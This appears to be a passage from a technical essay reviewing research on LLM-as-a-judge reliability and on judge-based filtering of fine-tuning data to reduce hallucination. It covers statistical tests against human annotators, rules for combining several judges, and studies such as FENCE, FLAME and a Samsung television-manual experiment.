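The flipped verdicts matter most for a gate, and on average the judges got only 50% of them right on FORTRESS and 63% on HarmBench. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini both scored 81% on AgentHarm, but Claude missed 5 of 16 violations and raised 1 false alarm, while Gemini missed 2 and raised 4. Gemini would be the better choice as a gate because it missed fewer violations.

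The essay results don't support Dev and colleagues' conclusion that layout changes affect judges' scores more than wording changes do. The judges gave the expected score to only 38% of exact copies and to 35% to 53% of reformatted essays, depending on the change, so they were unreliable on these essays whatever the layout.

Each test used only 10 to 16 items. If a judge gets 5 of 10 right, its true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 81%, so the table isn't enough to rank the four models. The tool is more useful than these first results, because a developer can run it on a few hundred items from their own pipeline.

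### Comparing a judge with human reviewers

Altered copies show whether a judge notices known changes. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a way to decide whether a judge is good enough to replace a human reviewer:

1. Have at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and have the judge label them too.
2. Leave out one person. For each item, compare how well the judge and that person match the remaining people.
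3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count toward both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
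5. Repeat this for each person, with a statistical correction for running several tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

For example, suppose the judge matches the others better than an expert does on 10 of 100 items, worse on 15, and equally well on 75. The judge then does at least as well as the expert on 85% of items, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 90%. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge has to beat 70%, and clearly does (p ≈ 0.002). With an allowance of 0.1, it has to beat 80%, and the difference is no longer significant (p ≈ 0.16). The allowance is largest for experts because their time is expensive, so the test is easiest to pass in the specialist fields where errors may do the most harm.

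Rare faults are a problem here too. In one set of summaries that Calderon and colleagues used, 89% of the majority ratings for consistency were 5, the top score, so a judge that always answered 5 would pass without detecting any faults.

Calderon and colleagues address this by giving more weight to items with rare labels. If 90 items are sound and 10 are faulty, each faulty item counts nine times as much as a sound one. The 100 items then carry only about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones. If 1 item in 1,000 is faulty, a random sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing no faulty items, so the developer has to add some on purpose.

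The original test also requires the same people to label all the items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It replaces one of three human labels on each item with the judge's label and measures how much agreement falls. By default, disagreement may grow by at most a tenth, so agreement of 0.60 may fall to 0.56. About 100 items are often enough for the test. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 35% of the combinations with a standard prompt and in 47% with each judge's best prompting method.

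Passing either test means a judge is about as good as one more reviewer. If the reviewers all overlook the same wrong dose, a judge that also overlooks it will look excellent, so a developer still needs to know how many planted errors the judge catches.

### Training a small judge on matched pairs

A judge that fails these tests can be trained. In labeled examples, a faithful answer and an invented one usually concern different questions, so they differ in many ways unrelated to faithfulness. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by training the judge on closely matched examples.

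For each labeled answer, one model writes another answer to the same question that should get the opposite label. If the source and the original answer both say 30 days, the new answer might say 60. A second model compares the two answers in both orders and must reach the right verdict each time. The small judge then trains on single answers and pairs, but in use it receives only one answer at a time.

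They trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on hallucinations, with equal numbers of faithful and hallucinated answers in the data. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels:

| Judge | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 88.7 |
| Trained on single answers | 94.9 |
| Trained on single answers and pairs | 99.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, untrained for the task | 91.0 |
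| GPT 5.6, untrained for the task | 87.5 |

This is a big improvement for a model that a developer can run cheaply. But the version with pairs had 1,538 training examples and the version without had 792, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. The test answers also came from the same dataset as the training answers, and errors from a different generator could be harder to spot.

Even a judge that scores 99.6 can be wrong on most of its flags when faults are rare. If its errors are evenly split between the two labels, it wrongly flags about 0.4% of sound answers. With 1 faulty answer in 1,000, about 1 flag in 5 would be right, compared with 1 in 55 for the judge trained only on single answers and 1 in 128 for the untrained judge.

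### Requiring every flag or accepting any

MagicSchool flags an item only if all runs fail it. A developer could do the reverse and reject an item if any run fails it. Suppose a judge catches 80% of faulty items and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and that three runs make independent errors. For 1,000 items, 100 of them faulty:

| Rule for rejecting an item | Faulty items caught | Sound items rejected | Items accepted | Residual rate |
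|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single run flags it | 80 | 45 | 875 | 2.3% |
| All three runs flag it | 51 | 0 | 949 | 5.1% |
| At least two of three flag it | 90 | 7 | 904 | 1.2% |
| Any of three flags it | 99 | 128 | 772 | 0.1% |

Rejecting an item only when all three runs flag it nearly eliminates false alarms but lets through more than twice as many faulty items as a single run. Rejecting an item when any run flags it leaves almost no faulty items but discards 14% of the sound ones. If the judge stops as soon as the outcome is certain, rejecting on any flag takes about 3.5 calls per accepted item, compared with 1.3 when all three flags are required.

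When drafts are easy to regenerate, rejecting a draft on any flag is clearly the better rule for a training set, and its advantage grows with every retry. If every draft contains an invention, the unanimous rule has a 96% chance of accepting one within five attempts, compared with 4% if any flag is enough to reject. Unanimity makes more sense if a flag sends the item to a person or, as in the cardiology loop, to a rewriter.

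Real runs aren't independent, so both rules will have weaker effects than in the table. MagicSchool's false alarms, for example, fell by only 40%. Pooling three runs roughly doubled recall in the cardiology study, but each run there seems to have started with a new answer.

Using different models helps more than repeating one, though less than their number suggests. Hossain and colleagues ran five small open-weight models with two prompts each. These ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Six leading models were worth 1.9 independent judges, and adding the five small ones raised this to 3.8. But more independence didn't guarantee better decisions. On one benchmark, a majority vote of three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for all eleven models.

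With many judges, a developer can also reject an output when more than one judge but less than a majority flags it. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary of research on judges that approve too readily, reports a worst-case error of 14.8% for majority voting among 14 judges. Rejecting an output when at least 4 of them objected cut this to 2.8%. This rule was also less affected by missing or garbled verdicts, which made up almost a tenth of the total. The best threshold will depend on how lenient the judges are, so a developer should choose it using labeled items.

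When a developer rejects every flagged item, the sound items lost aren't a random sample. MagicSchool's old sycophancy judge kept failing warm feedback that also corrected the student. A training set filtered by that judge would have lost many good examples of encouraging teaching, and generating more items wouldn't have replaced them, because the judge would have rejected those too. Before applying this rule, a developer should read a sample of the rejected items and fix the rubric wherever the same kind of good item keeps failing.

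## Whether the trained model hallucinates less: FENCE and a television manual

The developer's goal is a model that makes fewer things up, but even a perfect filter guarantees only clean training data. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, filtering hardly changed the trained model's scores. Two other studies measured hallucination in the trained model more directly. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, trained a judge called FENCE and used it to build training data. The resulting models made 37% to 49% fewer false statements and no fewer true ones. Lewis, White and colleagues (2025), in *Winning Big with Small Models*, fine-tuned a model to answer questions about a Samsung television manual. Training on synthetic questions and answers led to fewer hallucinations than training on crowdsourced questions, but the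 test was too small to be conclusive.

Removing errors from training data does seem to help. It can backfire, though, if the corrections bring in facts that the model doesn't know.

### Why cleaner data can give a less truthful model

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2 7B write biographies, which scored 39.1 out of 100 for factual accuracy. When the model could read retrieved passages, its biographies scored 55.4. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set of biographies and tested both copies without retrieval. The copy trained on the more accurate biographies scored 35.7, compared with 37.9 for the copy trained on those written without retrieval.

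A two-point gap on 183 test biographies could be chance, but preference training made it much larger. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one while keeping the model close to its starting point.

When the training pairs marked retrieval-backed biographies as better than the model's own, the score fell to 23.5, and the average biography contained 34.9 errors. When both biographies in a pair came from the model and the more accurate one was marked as better, the score was 41.6, with 20.7 errors. Lin and colleagues suggest that the retrieved facts were new to the model, so training on them taught it to write about things it hadn't learned.

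A good test of cleaning would therefore be to train copies of one model on three versions of the same drafts: untouched, with the claims the judge rejects removed, and with the same number of random claims removed. The version with random removals would show how much of any gain comes from shorter text. People, or a judge that had no part in the filtering, would then count the true claims, false claims and refusals in each copy's answers to new prompts.

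### How FENCE learns to judge

Xie and colleagues trained FENCE from Llama3-8B-chat. They collected public datasets in which people had judged whether a document supports a claim written by a model. The labels came without reasons, so they had Llama3-70B-chat write up to ten explanations for each example, each ending in a verdict. They kept only explanations whose verdict matched the human label, and 77.2% of the examples had at least one.

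They also searched Bing, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph for more evidence about each claim. If Llama3-70B-chat also reached the human verdict from the new documents, they added those documents to the training set. In a check of 45 examples, two explanations and one set of documents were faulty.

FENCE scored 74.7 in balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, the ten-dataset benchmark from the *MiniCheck* paper. The same model trained only on the original labels and documents scored 71.8, so the reported 2.9% improvement is in percentage points. *MiniCheck*'s much smaller model does just as well as FENCE, so a developer who needs only verdicts could use that instead. Unlike *MiniCheck*'s model, FENCE also explains what is wrong with a claim.

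### From judged claims to preference pairs

For each of 400 people, the generator writes five biographies. The pipeline works through them passage by passage:

1. Llama3-70B-chat splits the passage into claims, and the search tools collect evidence for each.
2. FENCE marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unverified, and explains why.
3. For each claim that fails, the pipeline asks the generator "Is this claim factual?" without showing it any evidence.
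4. If the generator answers "unknown", the claim counts as a lesser-known fact, and the generator deletes it. If it answers "true" or "false", it corrects the claim using FENCE's explanation.
5. The generator continues from the revised passage, so later text doesn't build on the error.
6. FENCE scores the five original and five revised biographies by their share of factual claims.

One draft described Ted Thompson as a football coach born on April 17, 1953. According to the evidence, he was a player and executive born on January 17. The generator's revision corrected his occupation and dropped the birth date.

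The generator first trains on the three best biographies of each person. DPO then pairs each of these three, as the preferred answer, with every lower-scoring biography of that person. If no scores tie, that gives 9 + 8 + 7 = 24 pairs per person, or 9,600 in total.

The check for lesser-known facts can let some through because it tests the generator on the false claim instead of its replacement. If the generator confidently answers "true" to the claim that Thompson was born in April, the pipeline inserts the January date even if the generator has never learned it. The check therefore measures the generator's confidence, which is only a rough guide to what it has learned.

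### What the models gained

Xie and colleagues tested the models on biographies of 100 other people. These are the average numbers of claims per biography:

| | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-chat, before | 10.7 | 17.0 | 38.6% |
| Llama2-7B-chat, after | 10.8 | 8.7 | 55.4% |
| Llama3-8B-chat, before | 17.8 | 17.2 | 51.0% |
| Llama3-8B-chat, after | 20.4 | 10.8 | 65.4% |

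The paper gives the gains as 16.86% and 14.45%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, the share of true claims rose by 44% and 28%.

The biographies became shorter, with 29% fewer claims from Llama2 and 11% fewer from Llama3. The number of true claims held steady or rose, so the biographies were no less informative on average. The models wrote more about famous people and less about obscure ones, whom they also refused to write about more often. The share of true claims rose within every popularity group, so the models didn't improve only by avoiding hard cases.

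Both models also improved on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 38.8% to 56.5% for Llama2 and from 58.9% to 67.1% for Llama3.

All these measurements were automatic. The biography test also used the same claim splitter and search tools as the training pipeline, so the models may partly have learned to write claims that these tools can confirm. The RAGTruth repairs showed that the size of an improvement can depend heavily on the judge that measures it.

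To separate scoring from revision, Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-chat in several ways, always with FENCE as the judge:

| Training method | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 17.2 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tune on the best original answer | 21.2 | 16.5 | 56.3% |
| Prefer corrected answers to originals | 20.7 | 14.4 | 58.9% |
| Prefer higher-scoring originals | 20.1 | 12.9 | 60.9% |
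| Prefer higher-scoring answers, originals or corrected | 20.0 | 11.1 | 64.4% |
| The same, but delete lesser-known facts | 20.4 | 10.8 | 65.4% |

Scoring the original answers without rewriting them accounts for 9.9 of the 14.5 points. Corrections add 3.5, and the rule against lesser-known facts adds 1.0. With only about 3,100 claims in each test, a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. The rule also helped when Xie and colleagues changed the number of preferred answers, but they tested on the same 100 people each time. A developer short of time should therefore start with scoring and preference pairs, and add rewriting later.

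The study also provides rare evidence that a better judge produces a more truthful model. When the untrained Llama3-8B-chat replaced FENCE as the judge in the three simplest methods, the share of true claims was 1.7 to 3.7 points lower.

The preferred training answers became more accurate with every round of revision, but the trained model stopped improving after the third round.

### What unfamiliar facts do to a model

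The rule against lesser-known facts is based largely on an experiment in which all the training data was true. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-S factual questions many times, with different example questions in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on new questions.

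The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and its accuracy on the test questions fell as it did so. A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

*K* is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned to answer, and *U* is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half of the training facts are unknown, accuracy is about 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% when it has learned both halves.

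After long training on unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions it had always got right before. Early stopping, at the point where the model scored best on a separate set of questions, prevented most of this loss and kept the figure at 95.6%.

A stricter filter isn't always better. Training only on facts the model always got right gave 40.5% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for facts it sometimes got right.

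In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) conclude that new facts overwrite old ones stored under similar names. The usual explanation is that training on unknown facts teaches a model to assert things it can't support. They taught a model the countries of invented places, some with names that resembled real cities, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes for names. With a million new facts, accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points for the city-like names and by at most 4 for the codes. If the model had learned a general habit of guessing, accuracy should have fallen by similar amounts in both cases.

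Their test covers only questions the model could answer before, so it can't show whether the model became more likely to guess about things it never knew. Other evidence suggests it did. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), earlier work found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers they saw for unfamiliar training examples.

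Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, provide a clearer test. They broke ordinary training answers into claims and asked the base model several questions about each to find out whether it could recall the fact. Then they trained Qwen 3 4B on versions of the answers with different shares of known claims. The models wrote biographies of 500 people:

| Known share of factual claims in training | Claims supported | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
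|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

All three training sets contained the same 302 examples of refusals. Yet the model refused often only when the other answers contained no claims outside its knowledge. When half of the claims were outside its knowledge, it almost never refused, as one would expect if those answers had trained it to reply regardless. Both explanations could be right, since interference could damage existing knowledge while imitation leads the model to guess.

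Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, Becker and colleagues' full method cut unsupported claims in the biographies from about 9,000 to 2,000, but it also cut supported ones from 5,061 to 2,561. The reported FActScore rose from 34.1 to 76.4, largely because the scoring treats a refusal as fully supported. The model refused 252 of the 500 requests, which alone accounted for 50 of the 76.4 points. FENCE's share of true claims is the number of true claims divided by all claims, so it doesn't count refusals as supported.

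Becker and colleagues also tested Lin and colleagues' remedy of training on the model's own answers to factual questions, and found that it did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. When they checked the model's own answers against Wikipedia and removed unsupported claims, the share of supported claims in the biographies rose from 34.0% to 42.3%, though part of that gain came from an added step that got the model to write longer drafts.

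A rule against unfamiliar facts makes no sense when the training data is meant to teach new ones, such as the contents of a company's manuals. For that case, Kaplan and colleagues instead penalize the model when its predictions move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. In their main experiment, this reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

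### The television manual

Lewis and colleagues gave the model the relevant section of the manual with each question, in training and in testing, so the model didn't need to know the facts beforehand. They counted any statement that wasn't in the section as a hallucination.

The crowdsourced data consisted of 534 questions that people wrote without answers, so Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered them. For the synthetic data, a model wrote two question-answer pairs for each of 208 sections of the manual. One synthetic set came from the same Llama model and another from GPT-4o. Models wrote the answers in every set, so the comparison is between human-written and model-written questions.

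GPT-4o also judged each answer, labeling it as good or as having a particular fault, such as a hallucination or a missing part, and explaining the fault. It then rewrote each faulty answer with as few changes as possible. The paper describes no threshold and no second check of the rewrites. Both synthetic sets and one version of the crowdsourced set went through this process, so the cleaning can't explain the difference between them.

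Lewis and colleagues measured hallucination in two ways. GPT-4o-mini calculated a FActScore against the manual for 50 test questions. Three doctoral students in linguistics also labeled each model's answers to those questions and to 50 harder ones from customer forums, many of which the manual doesn't answer:

| Training data for Llama-3-8B | FActScore | Hallucinations in 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
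| None | 0.908 | 13 |
| Crowdsourced questions, answers not cleaned | 0.880 | – |
| Crowdsourced, cleaned by Llama-3-70B | 0.820 | – |
| Crowdsourced, cleaned by a researcher | 0.881 | 14 |
| Crowdsourced, cleaned by GPT-4o | 0.897 | 13 |
| Synthetic, from GPT-4o | 0.912 | 9 |
| Synthetic, from Llama-3-8B | 0.921 | 7 |
| Synthetic, from Llama-3-8B, with added refusals | 0.946 | 6 |

The synthetic sets did better on both measures, although they were smaller and the 50 regular test questions were crowdsourced. But chance could easily produce a difference of 7 hallucinations against 13. Only the last model had significantly more good answers than the untrained one (91 compared with 75). Its data included 100 extra examples in which the section didn't match the question and the right response was to say that the answer wasn't there. Those examples are easy to make and are probably the most useful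 idea in the study.

Cleaning the answers with a weak judge seems to have done harm. The model trained on answers cleaned by Llama-3-70B scored 0.06 lower than the one trained on uncleaned answers.

Training on Llama's own text, known as self-training, worked about as well as training on text from the stronger GPT-4o. On the 534 crowdsourced questions, which neither trained model had seen in training, the order reversed and GPT-4o's text scored higher, at 0.896 to 0.888, but neither difference was significant. GPT-4o had corrected Llama's answers, so the self-training wasn't fully independent of the stronger model.

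Lewis and colleagues suggest that Llama learns better from text that resembles its own output. During training, a model predicts each word from correct preceding text, but in use it continues from its own earlier words, so one mistake can lead to more. Training on text like its own output should make the two situations more alike.

To test this, they measured how surprising each question-answer pair was to Llama and built two training sets, each half from GPT-4o and half from Llama. One used the less surprising pairs, and the other used the rest. The less surprising set gave a FActScore of 0.910, compared with 0.883 for the other (p = 0.001). This is decent evidence, but the more surprising pairs may also have been harder or contained more errors, and the paper doesn't compare the errors in the two sets.

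### Fewer errors, familiar text or a favorable measure

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) comes closest to the experiment that could separate these explanations. It fine-tuned three models either on Wikipedia text or on their own text, and kept the same number of claims for each training item. One filter kept the claims that Wikipedia supported, according to *MiniCheck*'s model. Another kept the claims that the model itself seemed to believe, according to a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. A third kept claims at random. These are the percentages of supported claims in new biographies:

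| Training text | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
| Wikipedia | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| Own text, random claims | 53.4 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| Own text, claims Wikipedia supports | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
| Own text, claims the model believes | 76.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 |

Removing errors helped. Across biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions, the Wikipedia-based filter beat the random one by 7 to 20 points. Shorter text can't explain the difference, because both filters kept the same number of claims.

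The model's familiarity with the claims also mattered. The filter based on the model's beliefs beat the one based on Wikipedia by up to 8 points, even though it left more errors in the training data. In six of the nine combinations of model and subject, the model's own text with random claims removed beat Wikipedia text, which had almost no errors. But the models trained on the Wikipedia text for ten times as many steps, and Gekhman and colleagues found that unfamiliar facts are most harmful when training is long.

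A measure that favors model-written text is unlikely to explain this finding. The same Llama model put the selected claims into prose for every training set, and *MiniCheck*'s model graded the results against Wikipedia. Any bias in the measure should have favored the Wikipedia text.

For the television manual, this explanation is harder to rule out. Training on the synthetic data produced answers about 40% longer than training on the cleaned crowdsourced data, and each extra instruction copied from the manual raises the FActScore by adding a supported claim. Lewis and colleagues also found that the standard version of the score misread numbered lists, for instance turning the fifth step into a claim that a PIN was 5. They fixed this by extracting claims from the whole answer at once. The human labels, which don't reward length, show a difference in the same direction, but confirming it would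 take a few hundred more labeled answers.
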